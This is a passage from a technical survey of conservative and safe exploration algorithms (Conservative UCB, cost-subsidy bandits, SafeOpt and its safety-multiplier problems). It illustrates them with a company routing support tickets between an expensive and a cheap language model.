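If the company doesn't know the default's quality either, the algorithm estimates it too and uses whichever of its bounds makes the reserve smaller. Wu and colleagues prove that this barely changes the guarantee on regret. However, Cheng (2026) points out in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* that it can waste a lot of evidence. Suppose the default's quality lies between 0.74 and 0.86, and a program compares an option's lower bound with 95% of the default's upper bound.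 If the option is the default itself, the program gets 0.74 − 0.817, or −0.077, because it counts the same uncertainty twice. The true figure is 5% of the default's quality, which is at least +0.037. Cheng avoids this error by putting a single confidence bound on the difference between the two options.

### What the caution costs

A simpler method is to use the default until the reserve can cover everything that might go wrong later, and then run an ordinary bandit algorithm. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst. If the ordinary algorithm has a worst-case regret of $R$ over the whole period, the initial stretch has to last about

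$$t_0 = \frac{R}{\alpha \mu_0}$$

rounds. In the ticket example, $\alpha\mu_0$ is 0.04, so the company waits 25 rounds for every unit of worst-case regret. If $R$ is 700, the first 17,500 tickets all go to the strong model. Whenever a better option exists, each of those tickets adds to the regret, so BudgetFirst multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor of order $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$.

Conservative UCB adds a term instead. Over $n$ rounds with $K$ alternatives, its worst-case regret is of order

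$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. The square-root term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the other term is the price of the floor. If the company plans for four times as many tickets, BudgetFirst's initial stretch roughly doubles, while the price of the floor under Conservative UCB hardly changes. The price also depends on how good the default is. If the default is nearly the best option, an extra ticket sent to it costs almost nothing.

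No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret of order

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{\alpha\mu_0},\; \sqrt{Kn}\right\},$$

which matches their result up to constants and a logarithmic factor. The proof requires the floor to hold only for the total at the end, so checking less often would not remove this cost in the worst case. *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* later sharpened the lower bound by calculating how much reserve an algorithm needs.

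Wu and colleagues tested their algorithm only on simulated data. The default had a quality of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6, and three had 0.4. With a tolerance of 10%, each default round adds 0.05 to the reserve and each trial of a 0.4 option subtracts 0.05, so an agent that knew the true values could try one of these worse options for every default round. Over about 4,000 runs per setting, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB. Unbalanced MOSS, which guarantees only the final total, had low regret but fell below the floor in the early rounds.

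Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found that Conservative UCB often stays with the default much longer than it needs to. In a simulation, they compared it with a version given the true reserve, which a real agent can't know. That version had almost the same regret as UCB with no floor, so nearly all of Conservative UCB's extra regret came from loose estimates of the reserve rather than from the floor itself.

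Garcelon and colleagues made two changes. First, their algorithm adds up the rewards earned in past trials and subtracts one safety margin from the total, instead of a separate margin for each option. The single margin is smaller because errors in different options partly cancel. With nine equally tested options, it is about a third of the nine separate margins combined. Second, when the most promising option is too risky, the algorithm looks for the next most promising one that passes the test before it falls back on the default. They simulated 70 problems with ten options each and reported the one where their method helped least. On that problem, the tighter margin alone cut regret by 43%, the wider choice alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%.

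Cheng's simulations measure how often a cautious agent falls back on the default. Each run had 20 past observations and 200 new rounds, with a tolerance of 5% and no initial reserve. When the past observations covered varied options, an agent with separate bounds and fixed charges used the default in 88% of rounds. Bounding the difference directly reduced this to 19%, and revaluing past trials reduced it to 0.5%. When the past observations came only from the default, the figures were 94%, 92% and 12%. The ticket company is in the second situation, since its records contain only the strong model's answers. Replaying old tickets through the cheap model would give it more varied data before the first live trial. Every simulated agent with a reserve test stayed above the floor, while an agent without one, given default-only records, fell below it in 16% of runs. In these simulations, quality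 does not drift and the agent has the right model of it, so they cannot show what happens when tickets become harder halfway through.

Wu and colleagues consider alternatives whose rewards change arbitrarily, provided the default's reward stays fixed. The floor still holds, but the dependence on $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ becomes quadratic, so the factor of 25 in the ticket example becomes 625. They leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

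### Different tickets and less frequent checks

So far, the agent has treated every ticket alike. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) lets it take the content of each ticket into account. Each combination of ticket and option is described by $d$ features, such as the ticket's length or whether it mentions a refund, and expected quality is assumed to be a weighted sum of these features. The agent does not know the weights, but it keeps a set of weights that are consistent with the results so far. It picks the option that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. Then it calculates what the reserve would be with that option under the least favourable weights, and uses the default instead if the reserve would be negative.

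The agent can now use trials on one kind of ticket to learn about others with similar features. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the extra regret from the floor stays below a constant however long the agent runs. That constant grows roughly with $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of features, so ten times as many features can make it a hundred times as large.

The floor still applies to the total over all tickets. To enforce a floor for each class, the company would have to keep a separate reserve for each, and the reserves for rare classes would grow slowly.

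Managers may also check results only every few days. Garcelon and colleagues adapt the test by letting the agent count the surplus it could still earn before the next check if it used only the default from now on. Suppose the company checks after every 1,000 tickets. The agent could then send the first 50 to an untested model and the remaining 950 to the strong one. Even if the untested model resolved nothing, the expected total would be 950 × 0.80 = 760, exactly at the floor. Under the round-by-round rule, the agent would have to wait until ticket 20 for its first trial. Less frequent checks speed up learning, but all the failures can then fall on the customers who write in first thing in the morning. The agent also has to know when the checks will take place, because if a manager may look at any moment, the floor has to hold in every round.

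### Conversations with several steps

The reserve is harder to manage when one action affects the next. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) examines several ways to define the minimum quality for such problems.

No agent can guarantee that the rewards it has actually collected will never fall below the required share of what the default would have collected, because even the best possible policy sometimes has bad luck. For example, a model that resolves 95% of tickets may fail on the first one when the default would have resolved it. If the outcomes are independent and the default resolves 80% of tickets, this happens 4% of the time. A floor on collected rewards would therefore need an extra margin for luck that grows with the square root of the number of steps.

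Averaging over luck solves this problem but can create others. A policy with an excellent long-run average reward may do badly in the situation where the agent uses it. The agent also cannot reliably estimate an average over everything the learning algorithm might have done, because it sees only one run. Garcelon and colleagues instead take the policies that the agent has chosen as given, average over the luck in carrying them out, and require the total to stay above the floor with high probability. Their algorithm, CUCRL2, proposes an optimistic policy for a stretch of steps, estimates its value pessimistically, and uses the default policy if that estimate would put the total below the floor.

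In a multi-step problem, returning to the default may not rebuild the reserve immediately. If the cheap model has promised a customer a refund that the company does not owe, the strong model inherits that conversation and may do worse than if it had handled it from the start. CUCRL2 also assumes ergodicity, so its guarantee does not cover irreversible harm.

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter floor, which the expected reward must meet in every episode. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a customer conversation, so an agent can no longer use good episodes to make up for later bad ones. The paper's algorithm, StepMix, combines the default policy with an optimistic one within each episode. For example, it might use the strong model for the first three steps of a conversation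 and the cheap one for the fourth. It switches earlier as its estimates improve. If one switching point is safe but the next earlier one is not yet safe, StepMix chooses between them at random, with probabilities set so that the pessimistic estimate of expected reward equals the floor.

A variant called EpsMix chooses at random, before the episode begins, which of the two policies to use throughout. With a default at 0.80, a floor of 0.76 and an optimistic policy whose lower bound is 0, the probability $\rho$ of using the optimistic policy satisfies

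$$\rho \cdot 0 + (1-\rho)\cdot 0.80 = 0.76,$$

so $\rho$ is 5%. That is one conversation in twenty, the same rate as one trial after 19 default tickets. At a lower bound of 0.70, both methods allow trials 40% of the time. The difference is that EpsMix has no reserve to draw on, so a month of good work doesn't permit a burst of trials. But the floor holds only when averaged over the random choice. A customer who draws the cheap model may still get service well below 0.76.

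Li and colleagues prove that both algorithms have the same leading regret term as an unconstrained learner, plus a term that does not grow with the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. Their simulations were very small, with five situations, five actions and three steps. Both algorithms reached the best policy without falling below the floor, while an unconstrained learner fell below it in the early episodes.

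These algorithms have to estimate how each action changes the situation, which is difficult for open-ended conversations. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) avoids that estimate by reusing records of past episodes. It gives an episode more weight if the new policy is more likely to produce it than the policies that generated it. This works only if the policies overlap enough. If the cheap model writes replies that the strong model would almost never write, the strong model's records provide little information about the cheap model.

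### Minimising cost instead of maximising quality

In all of these algorithms, the agent maximises the same reward that the floor protects. For Zonlex, that reward is revenue. The ticket company wants to lower cost without losing too much quality, so it needs to change step 2 of Conservative UCB. The agent could propose the cheapest option whose upper bound for quality is at least 0.76, rather than the option with the highest upper bound. Steps 3 and 4 stay the same.

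The floor still holds. Whenever the agent plays a proposed option, the pessimistic reserve is zero or more, and the true reserve is at least as large if the confidence intervals are correct. Whenever it plays the default, the reserve grows. This argument does not depend on why the agent proposed the option. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) relies on the same fact in GenCB, which adds a reserve test to any standard bandit algorithm. The test uses the rewards actually received and assumes that the next trial will earn nothing, so the floor holds with certainty. However, it needs a default whose reward is fixed or always above some positive minimum. The strong model earns nothing on one ticket in five, so the company cannot apply GenCB's guarantee to individual tickets.

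The regret guarantees of Wu and colleagues do not carry over to an agent that picks by price. To limit the number of trials of a poor option, their proof relies on the agent always picking the highest upper bound. The proof also counts lost reward, whereas the company wants to know how much money it wastes before it finds the cheapest acceptable model. Picking by price therefore requires new bounds on the excess cost, the number of trials below the floor, and how often the agent returns to the default. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) gives a similar warning about adding a conservative test to an algorithm built for a different constraint or different feedback.

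An agent that minimises cost can also misuse the reserve by continuing to use a model it knows is worse than the default, which an agent that maximises quality has no reason to do. For example, the cost-minimising agent could send 40% of all tickets to a model that resolves 70% of those it receives, and the average would stay at exactly 0.76 for ever, even though the agent was no longer exploring. A program that checked only the reserve would allow this. The modified step 2 prevents it by dropping a model once its upper bound is below 0.76.

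Juneja, Joe-Wong and Yağan (2025), in *Pairwise Elimination with Instance-Dependent Guarantees for Bandits with Cost Subsidy*, prove some of the missing results. Their algorithm tests the options from cheapest to dearest and compares each with a known reference option until one of them wins. It stops at the first option that is good enough. Both the excess cost and the total shortfall in quality grow only logarithmically with time. Juneja and colleagues count the shortfall separately for each round, so ten tickets at 0.86 do not make up for ten at 0.66. (A floor tied to an unknown best option, as in *Multi-armed Bandits with Cost Subsidy* (2020), is harder, because the agent first has to find out what the floor is.)

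But the algorithm only limits the size of the shortfall and does not keep the running average above the floor. It starts by trying the cheapest option repeatedly, when Conservative UCB would still be building up its reserve. The company could add a reserve test to keep the average above the floor, but this would delay the trials, so the bounds on excess cost would again need a new proof.

The router in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* has guarantees for both cost and quality, but its quality guarantee applies only to the final total. It assumes a fallback model with a known satisfaction rate above the target. For each request, it picks the model with the lowest value of

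$$\text{cost} - \lambda_t \times \text{optimistic estimate of satisfaction},$$

where the weight $\lambda_t$ rises after a bad answer and falls after a good one. The weight starts at zero, so the first request always goes to the cheapest model. To allow for chance, the router aims above the target by a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of requests. At 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives a margin of almost 15 percentage points for 10,000 requests. With a target of 76%, the router would then aim for nearly 91%, more than a default at 80% can deliver. The margin does not fit into the gap of four points until the company plans for about 137,000 requests.

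### Good past work and present failures

A cumulative floor suits Zonlex because money earned in March can cover a loss in April. It suits the ticket company less well, because good answers to other customers in March don't help a customer whose billing dispute goes unanswered in April.

After a long record of good work, the reserve can grow so large that the safety test in effect no longer limits the agent. After 10,000 tickets on the strong model, the reserve stands at 400, and the test would allow the agent to send 526 tickets in a row to a model that resolves none of them. Conservative UCB would drop that model after seven failures, because with the intervals used earlier its upper bound would then fall below 0.80. But the agent could send about 1,200 tickets in a row to a model that resolves 70% before that model's upper bound fell below the default's.

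Cheng's accounting removes part of the problem. Results from before the trial improve the estimates but add nothing to the reserve, and any initial reserve is one that someone chose deliberately. The company could also cap the reserve. Suppose it sets the cap at 4, values each trial at its lower bound at the time and never revises that value. If the confidence intervals are correct, no stretch of tickets, wherever it begins, can fall more than four expected resolutions below the floor. At most five tickets in a row could go to a model whose lower bound is still zero. But the agent could then no longer revalue past trials, which made a large difference in Cheng's experiments.

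*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* limits the total loss rather than the percentage lost. A 5% tolerance would permit a loss of 400 resolved tickets after 10,000 tickets and 40,000 after a million. The expected loss of the paper's algorithm, relative to the default, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each tenfold increase in traffic adds roughly a fixed amount to it. Limiting the total loss does not determine which customers bear it.

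The strictest approach is to drop the running total. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) require every choice to reach the required share of the default's expected quality. Good results from earlier choices can't offset a bad one, so a model with a lower bound of zero can never have its first trial. In these papers, options share features, so results from one can provide information about a similar one. The ticket company might use this approach to shorten the strong model's reasoning in small steps, since each setting is close to one it has already tested. For an entirely different model, it would first need evidence from outside the live queue.

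## How much work below the floor is unavoidable?

Conservative UCB keeps the running total above the floor, but it still sends some tickets to models that turn out to be below it. An agent can avoid all such trials by always using the default. If it has to find savings, however, some of these trials are unavoidable, and researchers have proved roughly how many.

### The cheapest option that is good enough

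*Multi-armed Bandits with Cost Subsidy*, by Sinha, Sankararaman and colleagues, starts with a business that sends text messages, such as login codes and order confirmations, through telecom aggregators. Each aggregator has its own price and delivery rate. Delivery rates are often not very high, and they change with outages and congestion. The business wants the cheapest aggregator whose delivery rate is at least $1-\alpha$ times the best available rate. It knows the prices but not the delivery rates, so it has to learn both the floor and which aggregators meet it.

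A running total would not suit this business. Sinha and colleagues argue that even a few rounds with a bad aggregator could be disastrous, because users who miss their messages may leave. They therefore measure two losses, round by round:

$$\text{quality regret} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{(1-\alpha)\mu^* - \mu_{a_t},\, 0\}\Big], \qquad \text{cost regret} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{c_{a_t} - c^*,\, 0\}\Big].$$

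Here $\mu^*$ is the quality of the best option, and $c^*$ is the price of the cheapest option that meets the floor. Suppose the strong model resolves 80% of tickets for 30 cents each, a middle model 77% for 12 cents, and a cheap model 71% for 5 cents. With a tolerance of 5%, the floor is 76%, so the middle model is the right choice. Each ticket sent to the strong model adds only to the cost regret, by 18 cents, and each ticket sent to the cheap model adds only to the quality regret, by 0.05.

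Neither term can go below zero, so good answers never offset bad ones. A router that has to meet its target only over the whole run, like the one in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, can therefore meet that target even if its quality regret is high.

### Paying to find out where the floor is

In an ordinary bandit problem with $K$ options, good algorithms keep the worst-case regret to about $\sqrt{KT}$. Sinha and colleagues prove that this is impossible here. For every algorithm there is a case in which the cost regret or the quality regret is at least of order

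$$K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

With ten options and 100,000 tickets, and leaving out constants, that is about 4,600 instead of 1,000.

The proof uses one free option, $K$ options that each cost 1, and a tolerance of zero. If all the options are equally good, the agent should always use the free one. But if one of the others is better by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the free option is below the floor. To find out, the agent has to try each costly option about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, for a total cost of about $K/\varepsilon^2$. If it doesn't check, it risks a quality regret of $T\varepsilon$. The two losses are equal when $\varepsilon = (K/T)^{1/3}$, and each is then $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. In an ordinary bandit problem, the checks would cause no loss when the options are equally good.

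So this worst case doesn't require any work below the floor. A cautious agent can limit the loss to extra spending by using expensive options until it knows how good they are. The ticket company can avoid most of that spending if it sets the floor relative to its default and has a long record of the default's results, because it then already knows where the floor is.

Obvious adaptations of existing algorithms do badly on this problem. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, draws a plausible quality for each option at random and picks the option with the highest draw. Sinha and colleagues adapt it by keeping every option whose draw is at least $1-\alpha$ times the highest one and picking the cheapest of those. They prove that its cost regret can grow in proportion to $T$, so it may never stop overpaying. This happens when the cheap options are only just above the floor, because their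 draws keep falling below it by chance and the agent keeps going back to the expensive option.

An adapted version of UCB has the same weakness in simulation. In one test with 10,000 rounds, a free option had a quality of 46%, an option costing 1 had 50%, and the floor was 45%. Although both options were above the floor, both adapted methods had a large cost regret.

A much cruder method, explore-then-commit, has a worst-case regret only about $\sqrt{\ln T}$ times the bound. It tries every option $(T/K)^{2/3}$ times, whatever the results. It then calculates the floor from the highest lower confidence bound and uses the cheapest option whose upper confidence bound reaches that floor. A version for unknown prices has the same regret guarantee. Slivkins calls the exploration phase of such methods "just terrible". With two models and 100,000 tickets, the agent would send 1,357 tickets to the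 cheap model even if that model failed on every one.

A method's worst-case guarantee can be a poor guide to how it performs in ordinary cases. Sinha and colleagues recommend the adaptive methods when the options differ clearly in quality, and explore-then-commit when the options are similar, as they often are for text messages.

### How many trials a cheap option needs

Knowing the floor exactly doesn't tell the agent which side of it the cheap model is on. Juneja and colleagues prove a lower bound for this in the paper that introduced Pairwise Elimination. If an option is cheaper than the right choice and lies a gap $d$ below the floor, the expected number of trials $n$ satisfies, for large $T$,

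$$\mathbb{E}[n] \gtrsim \frac{2}{d^2}\,\ln T.$$

This version assumes that individual results vary around the average with a variance of 1.

The cheap model might resolve 71% of tickets, in which case the agent should hardly ever use it, or just over 76%, in which case the agent should use it almost all the time. To do well in both cases, the agent has to tell them apart with a chance of error that shrinks roughly as $1/T$. This takes about $\ln T$ units of evidence, and a single trial supplies only $d^2/2$ of a unit on average.

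The bound applies only to agents that would do well in both worlds. An agent that always uses the strong model has no quality regret, but it overpays on every ticket if the cheap model is good enough.

For $d = 0.05$ and $T = 100{,}000$, the formula gives about 9,200 trials. Each falls short of the floor by 0.05 on average, so the total shortfall is about 460 resolved tickets. In general, the shortfall is $d$ times the number of trials, or $(2/d)\ln T$, so halving $d$ quadruples the trials and doubles the shortfall.

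A ticket is either resolved or not, and such results vary much less than the formula assumes. Juneja and colleagues also give a general form of the bound, in which the evidence per trial depends on the type of result. The table applies both forms to 100,000 tickets and a floor of 76%.

| True rate of the cheap model | Trials, variance of 1 | Shortfall | Trials, resolved or not | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
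| 66% | 2,300 | 230 | 450 | 45 |
| 71% | 9,200 | 460 | 1,750 | 88 |
| 73.5% | 36,800 | 920 | 6,900 | 170 |

These figures are only a guide, because the bound is asymptotic. It describes how the number of trials grows as $T$ becomes very large, and it guarantees nothing at 100,000 tickets. With a variance of 1 and a gap below about 1.5 percentage points, the formula gives more trials than there are tickets. The agent then can't identify the right model in time, but using the wrong one does little harm.

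Very bad models are easy to reject, so most of the trials go to models just below the floor. A company that screens out obviously unsuitable models in advance will be left mainly with these harder cases, which makes savings harder to find.

### Cost-Ordered Feasibility, step by step

Pairwise Elimination assumes a known reference option, such as the company's default. When the floor depends on an unknown best option, a version called PE-CS first identifies that option and then compares the cheaper ones with it. Juneja, Joe-Wong and Yağan (2026), in *Cost-Ordered Feasibility for Multi-Armed Bandits with Cost Subsidy*, point out that this can be wasteful. To reject a cheap model, the agent only has to show that it is too far below some other model, and it doesn't matter whether that model is the very best. Their algorithm works as follows:

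1. Sort the options by price, try each one once, and make the cheapest the candidate.
2. List the dearer options that might still rule the candidate out. These are the ones for which $1-\alpha$ times the upper confidence bound is at least the candidate's lower bound.
3. If the list is empty, accept the candidate and use it from then on.
4. Otherwise, calculate for each comparison an upper limit on the probability that the candidate is good enough after all, and multiply these limits together. If the product is below a preset error level, reject the candidate and go back to step 2 with the next cheapest option.
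5. If the evidence is not yet sufficient either way, collect more. If the candidate has had fewer trials than the most-tried option on the list, try only the candidate. Otherwise, try the candidate and every listed option that could still be the best. Then return to step 2.

Multiplying the chances in step 4 lets the agent combine weak evidence. If the candidate meets the floor, every option that looked better than the candidate must have looked better than it really was. If the chance of this is one in a thousand for each of three options, multiplying gives a chance of one in a billion for all three.

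Suppose the company has only the strong model at 80% and the cheap one at 71%. If the measured rates equal the true ones and the error level is the one used in the paper's experiments, the algorithm rejects the cheap model after about 16,500 trials. The shortfall is about 820 resolved tickets, compared with 88 in the table. The paper's guarantee allows an even larger shortfall of about $(16/d)\ln T$, or nearly 3,700 tickets, while sending every ticket to the cheap model would produce a shortfall of 5,000. The guarantee scales correctly with $d$ and $T$, but its constants are too large to help a company plan a trial of this size.

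The researchers tested the algorithm by simulating a service that chooses which genre to offer its users. They used average ratings from MovieLens (20 film genres) and Goodreads (8 book genres) as the qualities, and drew the prices at random. They made 50 runs of 5 million rounds each for each tolerance between 1% and 60%. Cost-Ordered Feasibility generally had a lower combined regret than PE-CS on both datasets. PE-CS's regret stayed high even at large tolerances, because it still spent many trials on finding the single best genre. At the smallest tolerances PE-CS was slightly better, since an agent then has to know the best option's quality precisely anyway.

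The adapted versions of UCB and Thompson sampling beat both algorithms at some tolerances and failed badly at others. In some runs, UCB settled on a genre below the floor and never recovered.

These results are encouraging, but the simulated conditions are still far from those of a real ticket queue. At 10,000 tickets a day, 5 million rounds would take 500 days, and the simulation keeps each option's quality fixed throughout. The regret measure used in the comparison also adds money and quality together, so an algorithm can have low regret and still do more work below the floor than another. The algorithm also does not use the content of a request. The researchers say that the right version for language-model routers would use it and would try very expensive options less often, but they leave that version to future work.

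### Evidence that does not come from live trials

The lower bound on trials applies when the agent can learn about an option only by using it. If the agent can learn another way, it may need far fewer trials, or none.

Recorded data is the cheapest alternative. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) cites a 2012 result by Shivaswamy and Joachims for ordinary bandits. If the old data come from the same conditions as the live traffic, an amount that grows only with $\ln T$ is enough to reduce regret from logarithmic to constant. Replaying 16,500 old tickets through the cheap model at 5 cents each would cost the ticket company about $825, plus the cost of grading the answers. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) describes a whole router that learns this way, using recorded answers from RouterBench because experiments with live models would be too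 expensive.

The assumption that recorded and live conditions are identical is the weak point. *Leveraging (Biased) Information* (Cheung and Lyu, 2024) proves that an algorithm can't reliably check this assumption itself. Any method that uses recorded data to beat ordinary UCB when the data match live conditions will do worse than UCB in some case where they don't, even with unlimited recorded data. Avoiding this requires knowing a limit $V$ on how far the recorded and live averages can differ.

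Their algorithm, MIN-UCB, calculates one upper confidence bound from the live results alone and another from all the results, with an allowance for $V$, and uses the lower of the two. Suppose the cheap model resolves 71% of 10,000 replayed tickets, with a sampling error of about one percentage point. If the live rate can differ by at most three points, it is no higher than 75%, and the company can reject the model without a single live trial. If the difference could be six points, the replay doesn't settle the question. (Cheung and Lyu's proofs are about ordinary regret, but the same arithmetic works for a floor.)

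Old logs can also be biased in a way that more data will not fix. If earlier staff sent only the easy tickets to a cheap model, its record will look too good. *Causal LLM Routing* presents a method that corrects for this selection, but a correction needs records of how the tickets differed. A simulator replaces past customers with simulated ones, which lets the company test situations that are rare in the logs. As with a replay, somebody still has to estimate how far its results could be from the real ones.

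The agent can also run the cheap model alongside the default and learn from the cheap model's answer, while the customer sees only the strong model's reply. In a software release, this step is called a shadow stage. Theorists study a version of this as the decoupled bandit problem, in which the agent uses one option in each round and observes another. The original motivation was radio, where a device can listen to one channel while transmitting on another. *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Decoupled Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025) gives an algorithm whose regret stays below a constant in stable conditions, however long it runs, whereas ordinary bandit algorithms cannot avoid logarithmic growth. If the results can change arbitrarily, this advantage disappears and the worst-case regret is again of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

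This method requires a second answer, so the ticket company pays 35 cents a ticket to run both models, compared with 5 cents for a live trial of the cheap model. The extra 30 cents raises the chance of resolving the ticket from 71% to 80%, so the company pays about $3.33 for each failure it prevents. That seems good value for a billing dispute but possibly too much for a question about opening hours. *ParetoBandit* (2026) notes that running all $K$ models on every request would multiply the cost by $K$. As with a replay, the company also has to grade answers that no customer saw.

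Predicting the results of the models that didn't answer is a partial substitute. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) reports that a router using predicted scores had lower regret than standard bandit methods from early in the run, but still did worse than routers given every model's real result. The predicted scores also have to track the real ones, and the company can check that only with some real results.

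Finally, the company may know something about the options in advance. Sinha and colleagues show that the worst-case regret falls to about $\sqrt{KT}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, if differences in price are never more than a fixed multiple of differences in quality. This assumption is doubtful for language models. It also rules out what the company hopes to find, which is two models of equal quality at very different prices.

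Knowing the floor as a number helps more if the company stops looking for the cheapest option. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) describes an algorithm that looks for any option above a known threshold. It picks a promising option, keeps using it, and starts again if the option's lower confidence bound drops below the threshold. If at least one option exceeds the threshold, the expected total shortfall stays below a constant, no matter how long the agent runs. A single run can still have a much larger shortfall, and the paper offers a variant that makes this much less likely. But the ticket company already has an option above the floor, since its strong model meets this goal from the first day at 30 cents a ticket.

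## How can an agent avoid failures it cannot undo?

An agent can stay above a floor on average quality and still cause a rare disaster. Suppose the cheap model deletes one customer's records in every 10,000 tickets. The share of resolved tickets falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and Conservative UCB counts the loss as offset once 19 tickets have gone to the strong model, even though the records can't be recovered.

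The company can't wait to see the problem in its data either. If repairing a wiped account costs $5,000 and a cheap answer saves 25 cents, one deletion cancels the savings on 20,000 tickets. To show with 95% confidence that deletions are rarer than one in 20,000 tickets, the company would need about 60,000 trials without a deletion. The agent therefore has to avoid such failures rather than make up for them later. It can expand a set of settings known to be safe, stay where it can return to safety, or hand control to a trusted policy before a failure happens.

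### Extending a set of safe settings

The ticket company could save money by having the strong model reason less. Suppose an effort dial runs from 10, the current setting, down to 0. The company knows that 10 is safe and expects 9 to perform similarly. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm built on this kind of expectation. SafeOpt looks for the best setting without trying any whose true quality is below a threshold $h$. One of the paper's applications is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where a bad setting can be painful. SafeOpt has no quality reserve, so good results at one setting never make a bad trial at another acceptable.

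The algorithm models quality as a smooth curve over the dial. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that treats results at nearby settings as related. For each setting $x$, the method gives an estimate $\mu_t(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$, which is small near tested settings and large far from them. The confidence interval is

$$\mu_t(x) \pm b_t\,\sigma_t(x),$$

and the multiplier $b_t$ has to be large enough for the whole curve to stay inside the interval at all times, with a stated probability.

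SafeOpt also needs a limit $L$ on how much quality can change from one setting to the next, called a Lipschitz constant. If $\ell_t(x)$ is the lower end of the interval at a safe setting $x$, the quality at another setting $x'$ is at least $\ell_t(x) - L\,|x-x'|$. The algorithm adds $x'$ to the safe set when

$$\ell_t(x) - L\,|x-x'| \ge h.$$

In the table, the quality floor is 76%, and moving the dial one notch can change quality by at most two percentage points. The company has tested each setting enough that the lower bound on its quality is half a percentage point below the true rate.

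| Effort setting | True share resolved | Lower bound | Worst case one notch down | Next setting allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 79.5% | 77.5% | Yes |
| 9 | 80% | 79.5% | 77.5% | Yes |
| 8 | 79.5% | 79% | 77% | Yes |
| 7 | 79% | 78.5% | 76.5% | Yes |
| 6 | 77.5% | 77% | 75% | No |

The agent stops at 6, even if setting 5 would meet the floor. It also can't skip a notch, because the worst case two notches below 10 is 75.5%. This caution requires a lot of data. An ordinary 95% interval needs about 25,000 tickets per setting to get a margin of half a point, although the Gaussian process can reduce that number by combining results from neighbouring settings.

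SafeOpt considers the settings in the safe set that might be the best or might show that further settings are safe, and tests the most uncertain of them. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every trial stays above the threshold and the algorithm eventually comes close to the best setting it can reach safely. It may never find a better setting that is separated from the safe set by settings below the threshold. As with Conservative UCB, the company can choose by price within the safe set without weakening the safety proof.

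Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded film ratings and on data from rats with spinal injuries. In both tests, SafeOpt very rarely chose anything below the threshold, while a standard algorithm without a safety rule soon did. The tests replayed past data or used models fitted to it, so neither was a live trial.

The resolution rate is the wrong safety measure for account deletions because it hardly changes when a record disappears. Later versions of SafeOpt allow separate safety measures, but such a measure has to change before the disaster happens. A robot's distance from water works because it shrinks as the robot approaches, whereas a count of deleted accounts stays at zero until the first one is gone.

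### How common practice breaks the guarantee

The proof of safety depends on the multiplier $b_t$. In the original paper it is

$$b_t = \sqrt{2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)},$$

where $B$ limits how large and how jagged the curve can be, $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ trials can reveal about it, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. Even with $\gamma_t = 1$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the interval after 100 trials extends more than 360 standard deviations to each side. An agent with such an interval would hardly ever find a new safe setting.

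Engineers therefore usually set the multiplier to 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of relies on some such shortcut, which voids the guarantee. To measure the consequences, they generated 100 artificial curves with a true $B$ of 10 and ran each method 10,000 times on every curve. (They define $B$ on a slightly different scale from the formula above.)

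| Method | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs on the worst curve | Runs that never started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual shortcut, multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Valid formula, $B$ too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Valid formula, correct $B$ (10) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% |
| Valid formula, $B$ too high (20) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% |

The valid formula in the table is newer and much tighter, and Fiedler and colleagues call SafeOpt with this formula Real-β-SafeOpt. It works if the user knows $B$. If $B$ is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the agent often can't begin. Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive a usable value of $B$ from what engineers normally know about a system. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats the criticism and concludes that nobody can currently ensure the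 safety of such algorithms in practice while that safety depends on $B$.

One fix is to estimate $B$ from the data, as *PACSBO* (2024) does. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately estimates it on the high side and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability.

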